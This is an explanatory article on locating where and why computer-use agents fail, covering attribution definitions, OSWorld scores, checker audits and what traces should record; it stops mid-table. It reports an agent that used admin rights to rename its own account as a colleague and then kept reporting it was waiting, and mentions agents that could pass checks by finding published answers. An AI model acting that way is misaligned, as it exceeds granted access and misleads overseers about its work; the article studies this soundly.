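# Diagnosing where and why language-model agents fail in multi-step computer-use tasks

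## What it means to locate a failure in a computer-use run

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a web browser or desktop computer for a user. Given a request such as "add up the monthly sales and draw a line chart", it uses the same windows, menus and buttons that a person would. Failure attribution means identifying what caused a failed attempt. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare agents, report only whether each task succeeded. That is enough to rank agents, but a developer who wants to improve one also needs to know why it failed, because an agent that misreads small text needs a different fix from one that drops half of its instructions.

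### The observe-act loop

The agent works in a cycle. Software around the model captures the current state of the computer, either as a screenshot or as page structure (the underlying text description of the buttons, fields and links in a web page or window). The model receives this with the request and a history of the run so far. It writes out some reasoning and picks an action, such as clicking at specific coordinates, typing text, pressing a key or running a command. The software executes the action, and the cycle repeats with a new view of the screen.

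A step is one turn of the cycle. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish; papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout. A trace is the stored record of a run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of a trace as containing the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action that actually took place and what the agent observed afterwards.

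*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop by splitting the state of the computer at step $t$ into two parts, $s_t = (h_t, o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent can see, and the hidden part $h_t$ is everything else, such as the contents of a configuration file that no window shows. The agent chooses its action $a_t$ based on the history $o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t$, and the computer then moves to a new state that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. So the agent acts on a partial view of the state, and anyone who later reads its screenshots has the same view.

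When the agent declares the task finished or reaches its step limit, a checker decides whether the attempt succeeded. The checker is usually a program that inspects the final state of the computer. For the sales request, it might open the saved spreadsheet and look for a row of totals and a chart of the right type. It returns only a pass or fail, without showing where in the run a failure occurred. A run can also pass despite mistakes along the way. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a wrong turn or a loop in 51% of successful runs by the phone agents it tested.

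### A step, a component or a decision

Locating a failure can mean different things. One is identifying the step where the run went wrong. In a run on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, an agent had to total monthly sales in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc and draw a line chart. The chart came out wrong because of what happened at step 21, in the dialog for choosing a chart type. A developer can use the step number to find the right screenshot, but still has to work out why that step went wrong.

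A component is the part of the agent, or of its surroundings, that malfunctioned. The usual families are these:

- A perception error is a failure to see correctly. The agent misreads a label, overlooks a warning or reports a button that does not exist.
- In a grounding error the agent knows what it wants to do but acts on the wrong element or position, or with the wrong kind of click.
- A planning error is a wrong goal, order or strategy, or a requirement that the agent drops along the way.
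- A verification error comes after the action. The agent does not check the result, misjudges it, or carries on as though an action without effect had worked.
- Some failures belong to the environment: a page that does not load, an unexpected system dialog, a step limit that cuts off a workable plan, or a faulty checker.

The step-21 mistake was a perception error, since the agent misread which option the dialog had selected. The boundaries between error families are partly a matter of convention, though. *CUADebug*, a study of failed OSWorld runs, has no separate verification family and groups misjudged progress and misread outcomes with bad plans under "task reasoning and control". Two papers can therefore report different shares of planning errors for the same runs.

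An agent's decision can affect a run long after the step in which the agent makes it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then asked somebody else the question and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. The researchers trace the episode to the agent's choice to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory, so a diagnosis that blamed one of the 81 turns of waiting would miss the cause.

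It also helps to separate whether an action was valid, given the true state of the task, from whether it worked, as *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) does. A click on the right button can fail because the page was still loading. The trace then contains a failed action but no bad decision, and the screenshot may look the same as if the agent had clicked the wrong spot.

### Three definitions of where a run failed

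Even a developer who wants only a step number has to choose a definition, and researchers use at least three.

The root-cause step is the earliest step that introduces a new mistake leading to the failure. To find it, the annotators in *CUADebug* confirm what is wrong with the final result, then work back through the trace, checking whether each suspicious step introduces a mistake or only inherits one. The first mistake in a run is not necessarily the root cause, because agents can recover from errors. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

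**The earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed.** This is the decisive step, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the standard formula. Write $\tau$ for the run, and let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take a step $t$ at which the agent made a mistake, and replace its action $a_t$ with a correct one. Everything before $t$ stays as it was. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. The decisive step is then

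$$t^{*} = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}.$$

(The original also has an index for which agent acted, because it covers teams of agents. With a single agent the index drops out.)

Zhang, Yin and their co-authors assume that the actions after step $t$ are also adjusted to be correct. If everything from step $t$ onwards goes right, the run succeeds whenever success was still possible just before $t$, so practically any mistake passes the test, including one that the agent noticed and repaired a moment later. Taken literally, the formula picks out the first mistake of any kind. Their human annotators more sensibly looked for the most severe mistakes, the ones that led directly to failure, but the formula does not include that judgement.

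*CORRECT* (2025) uses a similar formula that changes only the one step and makes no provision for later ones. If the later steps are replayed as recorded, a click may land on something else because the window looks different. Another option is to correct the step and let the same agent continue from there, as *TrajAudit* (2026) did for a random sample of 30 labelled steps in coding runs. This test is realistic, but the outcome depends partly on luck, since the agent may make a new mistake. *TrajAudit* also points out that a successful correction does not show the step to be the only cause.

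In the notation above, **the last point from which recovery was possible** is the largest $t$ for which some sequence of actions, starting from $s_t$ and fitting within the remaining steps, ends in success. After this point, neither a monitor nor a human supervisor could have saved the run.

Nobody can try every sequence of actions to show that recovery was impossible, so researchers tend to rely on what the agent did instead of what it could have done. Zhao, Li and their co-authors mark a "lock-in" point, after which they see no correct recovery in the trace, and they say this is an observation about the run, not proof that recovery was impossible. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the "first unrecoverable failure", which in practice means the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. This rule often picks an early step, because agents fail to recover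 from many mistakes that were easy to fix.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), which deals with agents that search for information, places the decisive step where the wrong path began rather than at the last chance to rescue the run. The reason given in its labelling instructions is that almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later. The start of the wrong path seems the right choice for assigning blame, but the last chance is more useful for deciding when a supervisor should step in.

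### The chart run under each definition

The LibreOffice run comes from *CUADebug*'s set of hand-labelled failures. The task was to compute monthly totals in a new row named "Total" and create a line chart with the months on the horizontal axis. At step 21, with the chart wizard open, the agent reasoned that the subtype "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot shows "Points Only" highlighted. The agent continued through the wizard and produced a chart of unconnected points.

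Under the earliest-new-mistake rule, the failure is at step 21, and two annotators agreed on that step with high confidence. The later steps in the wizard are wrong only because they build on the misreading at step 21.

Correcting the run also gives step 21 as the answer. If the agent had clicked "Points and Lines" at that step and finished the wizard properly, the chart would have had its lines. But the two answers would differ if the agent had also misspelled "Total" at step 9 and fixed the typo at step 10. The root-cause step would still be 21, because the typo played no part in the failure. The formula, read literally, would return step 9, because the run would succeed if the typo were corrected and everything afterwards went right.

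The last point of recovery is much later. LibreOffice lets a user change the type of a finished chart, and the chart was visibly missing its lines once it was on the sheet. The trace belongs to a set of 50-step runs. If the agent had all 50 steps and needed four to open the chart, change its type and save the file, it could still have rescued the task after step 46. Barke and colleagues' rule gives step 21 instead, because the agent never recovered from its misreading there. So this short, uncontroversial failure can be placed at step 21 or step 46, and counting a harmless typo would add step 9 as a third possibility.

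### How far the definitions diverge in practice

Wang, Wen and their co-authors located the earliest fault behind the failure in 88 runs from Who&When, a set of multi-agent failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published. They compared each fault with the decisive step that human annotators had marked. The two were the same step in 40 runs. In 37 runs, the earliest fault came before the marked step, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step merely acted on it. In the other 11, it came after the marked step, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake that the annotators marked and then failed for a different reason.

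Read literally, the formula should hardly ever select a step later than the root cause, so these 37 labels probably reflect human judgment about which mistake mattered most. The comparison should be treated with some caution because a language model did the tracing and no human annotators repeated it. The runs were also mostly text, with some web browsing.

Barke and colleagues disagree with the Who&When label about where one run failed. At step 3, a web-browsing agent could not open some documents, and Who&When labels this step as the failure. The coordinating agent then switched to a file-reading agent and work continued. At step 33, the file-reading agent tried to open a file at a path that did not exist, although it had saved the download somewhere else, and the run never got past this error. Barke and colleagues therefore label step 33. A diagnostic method that chose step 3 would be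 correct under the Who&When label but thirty steps off under theirs.

Zhao, Li and their co-authors give the most complete data on how many steps separate the decisive error, lock-in (when the run can no longer recover) and the first visible sign of trouble. Across 1,184 failed command-line runs, the median step was 7 for the error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the visible sign. The gap between error and lock-in within a run was typically shorter than those figures suggest, with a median of one step, though 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

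Some papers mix the definitions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge model, a language model that examines another agent's run, to find one critical step. The instructions mention the root cause, the error without which the run could have succeeded, and the error that made recovery unlikely. *CORRECT* introduces decisive errors as those that make success impossible, but then defines them by the earliest correction that changes the outcome. In the chart run, the misreading at step 21 fits only some of these descriptions, because it caused the failure without making success impossible. Labels based on mixed descriptions are hard to compare with those from other papers.

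### Why screens are harder to diagnose than text logs

Conventional programs often stop with an error message where they break, but agents often continue after a mistake. Huo and colleagues note that in a long run, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. This delay affects every kind of agent, but it is longer in graphical software because a program will accept many sensible-looking operations on the wrong object. *CUADebug* includes a run in which the task was to turn barely visible slide numbers red. At step 2, the agent meant to select the number's text, but its single click selected the surrounding frame. The number was still faint grey after many more formatting steps. Someone looking at the final slide could see that something had gone wrong, but not that the click at step 2 was responsible.

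The visual cues can be tiny. In the slide case, the editable number was a very small target inside a larger box, and a single click and a double click led to different states. In the chart case, the evidence was a highlight on one of several options in a dialog. The agent's written reasoning at step 21, that the right subtype is selected and so it should continue, is coherent on its own, and only the screenshot contradicts it. When a text-based shopping agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, Barke and colleagues' system can mechanically recount the options in the store's reply and catch a wrong total. A highlight in a screenshot can't be checked by recounting a list, so whoever diagnoses the run has to look at the image and read it better than the agent did.

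Some actions do nothing. A click on a greyed-out button, or a few pixels beside a live one, may produce no message and leave the next screenshot the same as the last. In their phone study, Zhang, Liang and colleagues label steps that cause no meaningful change "stagnation". They also record continuous video, because pages load and pop-ups appear between screenshots, and a pair of still images may not show whether an action failed or was just slow.

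Text interfaces have silent failures too. In one of Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs, the command to move into a project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The mistake surfaced at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. The chart wizard never produced an error message like this, because a chart made of points is valid.

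Bang and colleagues point out that a hidden configuration file can differ between two states whose screenshots are identical. To test whether an agent has returned to an earlier state, they therefore compare the screens and also replay the actions that originally followed, to see whether the task still ends in success.

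## What success rates measure and what audits of them have found

Researchers who study failed runs usually rely on the benchmark's checker to identify them. If the checker is wrong, they may look for a faulty step in a run that completed the task, or blame the agent for failing an impossible task. The same errors affect the success rate, which is the share of tasks that the checker passes. They matter more as scores rise. When an agent passes nine tasks in ten, a handful of checker errors can make up a large share of the few remaining failures.

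### Where scores stand

OSWorld has 361 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that agents are not penalised for reaching the right final state in an unexpected way. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the software lacks the requested feature, and the agent is supposed to report this.

The current edition, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. XLANG Lab, which built the benchmark, reported in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that the best system at the time passed 60.8% of tasks. People passed about 72% in the original study.

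A year later, the top scores left little room for improvement. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 second at 86.0%, both with a limit of 100 steps. The first is a framework built around a model and can run code as one of its actions, while Fable 5 worked through the graphical interface alone. Each score comes from a single pass through the tasks, and the two differ by about 15 tasks. Steel.dev, another site that tracks results, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%.

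*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a harder successor built by XLANG Lab and its collaborators. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, match travel charges in a bank account, and recover employee details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. The lab hosts its own copies of the email, banking and chat services so that they don't change between evaluations.

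OSWorld 2.0 reports strict completion, which is the share of tasks the agent finishes in full, and a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had 20.6% strict completion, and later models have scored well above that. The newest figures, for version 2.1, are on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Anthropic announced that model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results on the August release of version 2.0, and Steel.dev collects other developers' figures along with their settings.

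| Agent | Version and settings | Strict | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release, 500 steps | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, 500 steps, run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2.0, August release, Meta's own control software | 32.0% | 66.9% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
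| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.0, August release, offline tasks, best of three runs | – | 69.2% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 79.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 81.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 87.2% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 89.3% | Anthropic |

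The offline tasks are the subset that works without internet access. GPT-6 Astra appears twice, with partial scores seven points apart, although both cover offline tasks. Changes to the tasks, grading or control software could each explain the gap. So the climb from 54.8% in June to 89.3% in November reflects both better agents and a different test. The highest scores in the table are all partial scores. The best strict score is 41.7%, from a run with modified tasks and grading, and the best without such changes is 32.0%.

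### Strict completion and partial score

Each OSWorld 2.0 task has a list of checkpoints, 27.25 on average, which the checker applies to the final state of the computer. Epoch AI describes strict (or binary) completion as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction satisfied per task. Suppose checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ has weight $w_{ij}$, with the weights in a task adding up to 1, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the final state satisfies the checkpoint and 0 if not. Over $N$ tasks,

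$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j c_{ij}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}.$$

On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that misses only one scores zero on the first measure and more than 96% on the second.

In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar average partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. An average near 49% can come from many half-finished tasks or from a mix of completed tasks and tasks that scored zero. In the benchmark authors' analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Opus 4.7 must therefore have scored higher on the remaining tasks to reach a similar average.

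The authors conclude that the Claude Opus models are better at turning partial progress into completed tasks. The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker than it looks, because its lead over GPT-5.5 is about six tasks out of 108 and it reached its 18.2% completion rate in a setting that let it send several actions in one step. With one action per step, it completed 13.9% of tasks, barely more than GPT-5.5, while its partial score stayed at 49.1%. Opus 4.8 supports the conclusion better, since it completed 18.5% of tasks with one action per step and had a partial score of 49.3%.

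The two measures can move in opposite directions. Steel.dev lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 33.9% partial and 9.3% strict with medium thinking, and at 41.5% partial and 8.3% strict with maximum thinking. With maximum thinking, the model passed more checkpoints but finished about one fewer task, a drop that could easily be chance.

Both measures also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* gives Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. With 500 steps it gained a little over a third of the points it had missed with 150, probably because it had run out of steps before reaching that work. GPT-5.5 went from 46.7% to 49.5% and then stopped improving. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 always bundles multiple actions into a single step, while this version of Opus 4.7 did not.

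Strict completion rates were lowest on long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on long tasks remained high.

### What a checkpoint can and cannot explain

Checkpoints narrow down what is wrong with the result. If a claim has the right amount and receipts but the wrong employee details, a developer knows which part of the work to look at. If the run were only marked as a failure, the developer would have to search all of it, which may mean several hundred steps.

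Checkpoints do not show how a result came about. Suppose the agent misses the checkpoint in the expense task that requires the employee's identification number. The agent may never have opened the earlier report, which is a planning error. It may have opened the report and misread a digit, or typed the correct number into the neighbouring field. Or the form may have rejected the entry and the agent carried on. Each fault needs a different fix, but the checkpoint result is the same for all four.

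The number of missed checkpoints is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes. An agent that overlooks the new email could miss every checkpoint that depends on it, so ten missed checkpoints may result from one decision. Because the checker scores only the final state and accepts the checkpoints in any order, its results don't show which one went wrong first.

This limit also affected the benchmark's own analysis of which difficulties defeat agents. Each task was tagged with the difficulties it contains, such as conflicting documents or information that arrives late. A low score on tasks with a given tag did not show whether agents could handle that difficulty, because an agent might have failed before reaching it or earned credit through a shortcut around it. The researchers therefore labeled each run by whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never faced it.

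### Correct work that a checker rejects

All this assumes the checker is right. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the original OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, outside users still reported around 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them to produce OSWorld-Verified.

Some problems came from changes to websites outside the benchmark. Shopping and search sites began blocking automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, and speedtest.net removed a download button that one task relied on. Other problems came from task set-up. One task asked the agent to paste an image "where my cursor is", and the set-up script placed the cursor by pressing the down key eight times in LibreOffice Writer. If Writer had not finished loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else, and the agent faced a different task from the one the checker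 would score.

Most faults in the checkers themselves arose because the person who wrote the task had one solution in mind and agents found others. Asked to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, an agent could also double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone. Both are reasonable, but the checker accepted only one. An instruction to join two data files did not specify what to do with the second header row. Task writers labeled some tasks "impossible" because they had not thought of a workaround, such as using an extension to change the background of the code editor VS Code. An agent that did what the user wanted on those tasks was marked as failing because it had not given up.

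Where it could, the lab changed the checkers and left the tasks alone, so that new scores would stay roughly comparable with old ones. It added alternative reference answers, allowed some variation in colours, and set the spreadsheet comparison to ignore details such as a dollar sign in a currency column. These changes allow more correct work to pass, though looser comparisons may also pass work that is slightly wrong. The 300 reports can't be converted into an error rate because they mix checker faults with network failures and vague instructions.

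### An audit of 150 failed runs

Estimating how often benchmarks mis-score agents requires judging recorded failures again. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* for 150 public runs from five benchmarks. They ran no agents themselves and used only runs with records of the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

They drew 60 failures from OSWorld-Verified, 20 from each of three agents, and spread them across types of application. They took another 98 from AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' 2025 collection of web-agent runs, rotating through the agents within each of four web benchmarks. They used eight of the 158 to calibrate the labelling rules and then excluded those eight.

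Each remaining run received one of four labels. A run was a genuine failure if it did not satisfy the task and a human grader would also reject it. It was a false negative if it did satisfy the task. A task was broken if its instructions were infeasible, its reference answer was out of date, or the environment blocked completion. A run was labeled "unclear" if the record did not contain enough information to choose another label.

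Two judge models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74. Two groups of people, also working independently, then reviewed those 74 runs and a random sample of 30 on which the models had agreed. These 104 runs received the label the groups agreed on, or one chosen by majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 labels come from the two models alone, so they could still contain errors that both models tend to make.

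| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failed runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Text of the answer, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in the business software ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
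| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer from the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). False negatives made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%. Of the other 127 runs, 122 were genuine failures, mostly errors of verification and planning, and five were unclear.

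The kind of error depends on how each benchmark works. WebArena grades partly by comparing text, and one agent failed a task even though it correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, out of the top ten posts in a books forum. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine whose folder of battery information was empty. OSWorld includes impossible tasks on purpose, but this one was impossible by accident, so the checker required an answer that no agent could have found.

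OSWorld's ten wrong verdicts are perhaps the most informative, because those runs came from the repaired edition. After two months of fixes, the benchmark evidently still did not account for every valid solution.

The figures for single benchmarks are very rough. By the same interval method, WebArena's 5 out of 23 is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's count of zero is consistent with a rate as high as 14%. The 15.3% figure is an average over a sample in which the researchers chose how many runs each benchmark would supply, so it does not describe benchmarks in general. More runs from WorkArena would have lowered it.

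### What the error rate does to a score

Take an agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks. If the audit's rates hold for its 30 failures, 3.2 of them are false negatives and 1.4 are broken tasks. The false negatives belong with the passes, and the broken tasks should drop out of the count:

$$\frac{70 + 3.2}{100 - 1.4} = \frac{73.2}{98.6} \approx 74\%.$$

Sampling error in the false-negative rate alone could put this figure between about 73% and 76%. The figure also counts the unclear runs as genuine failures, which makes little difference.

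A much bigger assumption is that none of the 70 passes was wrong. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can only raise a score. If a share $f$ of the passes did not complete the task, the numerator becomes $70(1-f) + 3.2$. At $f = 6\%$, which is about four runs, the corrected score is back at 70%. With more wrong passes than that, the published score is too high.

The calculation also applies the audit's rates to a different agent, and they may not transfer, because the share of failures that are false negatives depends on how many genuine failures there are. In the example, the checker rejected 3.2 of 73.2 correct runs, or 4.4%. Suppose it rejects the same share of a stronger agent's correct runs, and that agent passes 90 of 100 tasks. The agent must then have done about 94 correctly, so about four of its ten recorded failures are false negatives. The real proportion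 might be higher or lower, because a stronger agent may find more unusual solutions or may have learned during training what checkers accept. But among failures collected from the best agents on OSWorld-Verified, probably more than 15% are spurious. The 4.2-point gap between the top two entries is also about the size of the correction in the 70-pass example.

### Wrong passes, and models as checkers

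Dong and colleagues leave the matching audit of passes as an open task. Wrong passes can arise in several ways. While testing the benchmark, the OSWorld 2.0 team considered a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looked only at the points along the way would also pass a driving route. Some tasks prescribe a method, and checking the finished file does not show whether the agent used it. An agent with web access may also find a benchmark's published answers during the run and reach the correct final state without doing the work.

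OSWorld 2.0 searched for such loopholes by reviewing tasks by hand, having coding agents write tests that try to cheat, and reading the runs of strong agents. Two people also completed each task from start to finish. These checks should have removed many wrong passes before release, but they do not measure the rate of those that remain.

One alternative to rigid scripts is to have a model judge the results. OSWorld 2.0 does so sparingly, for questions such as whether an email suits its context. The judge completes yes-or-no checklists, which account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of any task's score. The developers accepted a judge's instructions only if several models using them accurately graded both correct results and similar-looking wrong ones. The choice of judge also varies between published scores. The developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic used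 Claude Opus 4.8 to grade its run of Fable 5.1.

Researchers have begun to test the methods used to judge whether agents succeed. According to Dong and colleagues, AgentRewardBench showed that scripted checks on web tasks often have high false-negative rates, which is consistent with their own WebArena result. It also tests judge models for biases, such as a preference for long answers or for a model's own output. CUARewardBench (2026), by Lin and colleagues, distinguishes between judging whether the finished task counts as a success and assessing the process that led to it. A judge model could do the first well and still be of little use for finding the faulty step.

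Dong and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues, in which a judge that examined the whole run agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, against about 70% for a simple prompt. The 90% can't be compared directly with the script's 15% error rate, because it covers all runs, while the 15% covers only those the script marked as failures. In the example of 100 tasks, the script made 4.6 errors if all its passes were right, whereas a judge with 90% agreement would differ from the experts on ten. The judge is more accurate only if scripts also pass a fair amount of bad work, and the audit contains no evidence on that.

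Judges can also differ considerably from each other. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, GPT-5.5 marked 13.5% of the benchmarks' verdicts as wrong and Claude Sonnet marked 7.7%, while the two human groups marked 13.5% and 20.2%. This set exaggerates the differences because it includes every run on which the models disagreed. Still, a benchmark that relied on Claude Sonnet alone to catch its checker's mistakes would have flagged fewer than half as many verdicts as the stricter human group did.

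## What a recorded run must contain for its failure to be explained

Dong and colleagues could re-judge old failures because each run came with screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. For eight of the 122 genuine failures, this record still didn't show whether planning, execution or checking had gone wrong. Many logs contain much less, and running the agent again may not recover the missing evidence, because the agent may fail differently or succeed. Developers therefore have to decide what to record before a failure happens.

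### What each part of a trace can expose

A recorded run must include the screens before and after each action. The first shows what the agent could see when it chose the action, and the second shows the result. If the agent's reasoning contradicts the first screen, it probably made a perception error. If it continues as though the second screen showed something else, it made a verification error. *CUADebug* pairs the two screens with the agent's stated intention for this reason. Two identical screens suggest that the action did nothing. In one run on the business benchmark WorkArena, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. They have not tested one, and slow page loads would cause false alarms.

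The trace should keep the image that the model received, which may be smaller than the original screenshot. A reviewer looking at the full-size image might see a highlight that was not visible in the smaller one, and blame the model's visual perception for a fault in the control software.

Models express positions in different ways, so a recorded run must contain both the coordinates the model gave and the ones the software executed. *DeskForge* (2026) has its models give positions as fractions of the screen, from 0.0 at the left or top edge to 1.0 at the right or bottom. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, uses pixels on a 1920 × 1080 desktop, and the control software converts the coordinates of any model that works with fractions or smaller screenshots. Suppose a model sees a 1280 × 720 copy of the desktop and clicks its centre, at (640, 360). The software should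 convert this to (960, 540). If it doesn't, the click lands too high and too far left, and the trace seems to show a grounding error. By comparing the two sets of coordinates, a developer can see that the model aimed correctly and the software skipped the conversion.

On the desktop, page structure is usually recorded as the accessibility tree, the list of interface elements that programs expose to screen readers. It helps with grounding errors because a reviewer can look up which element lay under a click and perhaps whether it was disabled. Dong and colleagues note that page structure can contain meaning that the pixels obscure, while screenshots keep visual relationships that accessibility trees lack.

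**Tool outputs and errors** expose many environment failures, such as a refused login, a missing file or an exceeded request limit. They are less useful for diagnosing mistakes in graphical software, which often produce no error.

Timestamps help a reviewer tell a missed click from a slow page. If the trace records when the agent clicked and when the next screenshot was taken, the reviewer can at least see how long the page had to respond. Timestamps also show when an agent was too slow, for instance when a countdown link expired before the agent acted.

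**Environment version.** Dong and colleagues want benchmarks to hold constant and publish the operating-system image, the application versions and the packages that control the mouse or browser. They argue that the same model can perform well with one set of control software and badly with another. Without version numbers, a developer who reruns a failed task and sees it succeed can't tell whether the agent succeeded by chance or because an update moved a menu.

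A recorded run must contain enough information to restore the machine to its state at an earlier step. The screen doesn't show all the relevant state, such as the clipboard, unsaved changes and configuration files. A developer also needs to restore the earlier state to test whether a different action would have made the run succeed. Recordings can include a snapshot of the whole machine at each step, but this can take gigabytes. It takes less storage to save only the starting state and repeat the recorded actions up to the step in question, as replay experiments do. Replay works only if the software responds the same way each time, so it suits a virtual desktop much better than a live website.

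### What judges miss without screenshots

Dong and colleagues tested how much the images matter by withholding them from their two judge models. GPT-5.5 then changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. Without the images, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. Agreement between the two models fell from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60.

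The fall in detected false negatives is the most informative result. To overturn a checker's verdict of failure, a judge needs to see that the work was done, and often only the screen shows this. An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence, since failing agents say this too.

Some of the eight or nine percent of verdicts that flipped might have done so anyway if the same judge had read the run a second time. But this test covered only whether the run had failed. Finding the faulty step should depend more on the images, because a wrong highlight or a misplaced selection may be visible for only a few steps.

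### Can models tell what an action changed?

Screenshots help only if the judge can read them. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can work out from screenshots what happened on a desktop. People carried out 50 office tasks on Ubuntu Linux, using about 15 applications, while a program recorded every mouse and keyboard event and captured ten images a second. The correct answers come mainly from this input log, and a person checked each item.

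The benchmark has 2,013 items of two kinds. In 1,550 of them, the model is given one screen from shortly before an action and one from shortly after, with no description of the task. It must identify whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed or pressed a key command, and give details such as the position of the click or the exact keys.

In the other 463 items, the model gets three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording, and the model must pick it out and order the remaining two. The model isn't told which items have a decoy. Random guessing would get 8.3% of the ordering items right.

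Three kinds of screen change make this hard:

- A hidden change leaves little or nothing to see. Saving a document may alter one character in the title bar, so a judge may conclude that the save failed.
- A delayed change arrives after the screenshot. A click that worked looks like one that missed, and when the effect does appear, the judge may credit it to the next action.
- An unrelated change, such as a notification or another window jumping to the front, can look like the result of whatever the agent did last.

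These problems also affected the benchmark itself. The recorder produced 2,732 before-and-after pairs, and human reviewers kept only 1,550. They dropped pairs in which the second screen did not clearly show the action's effect, or in which more than one action could explain the change. So for about 43% of the pairs, two screenshots were not enough to establish what the person had done, even though the recorder captured ten images a second, which is a strong reason to log the action itself. The scores below therefore come from the clearer cases.

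| Model | Ordering fully correct | Decoy identified | Type of action, average F1 | Clicks, F1 | Drags, F1 | Exact keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
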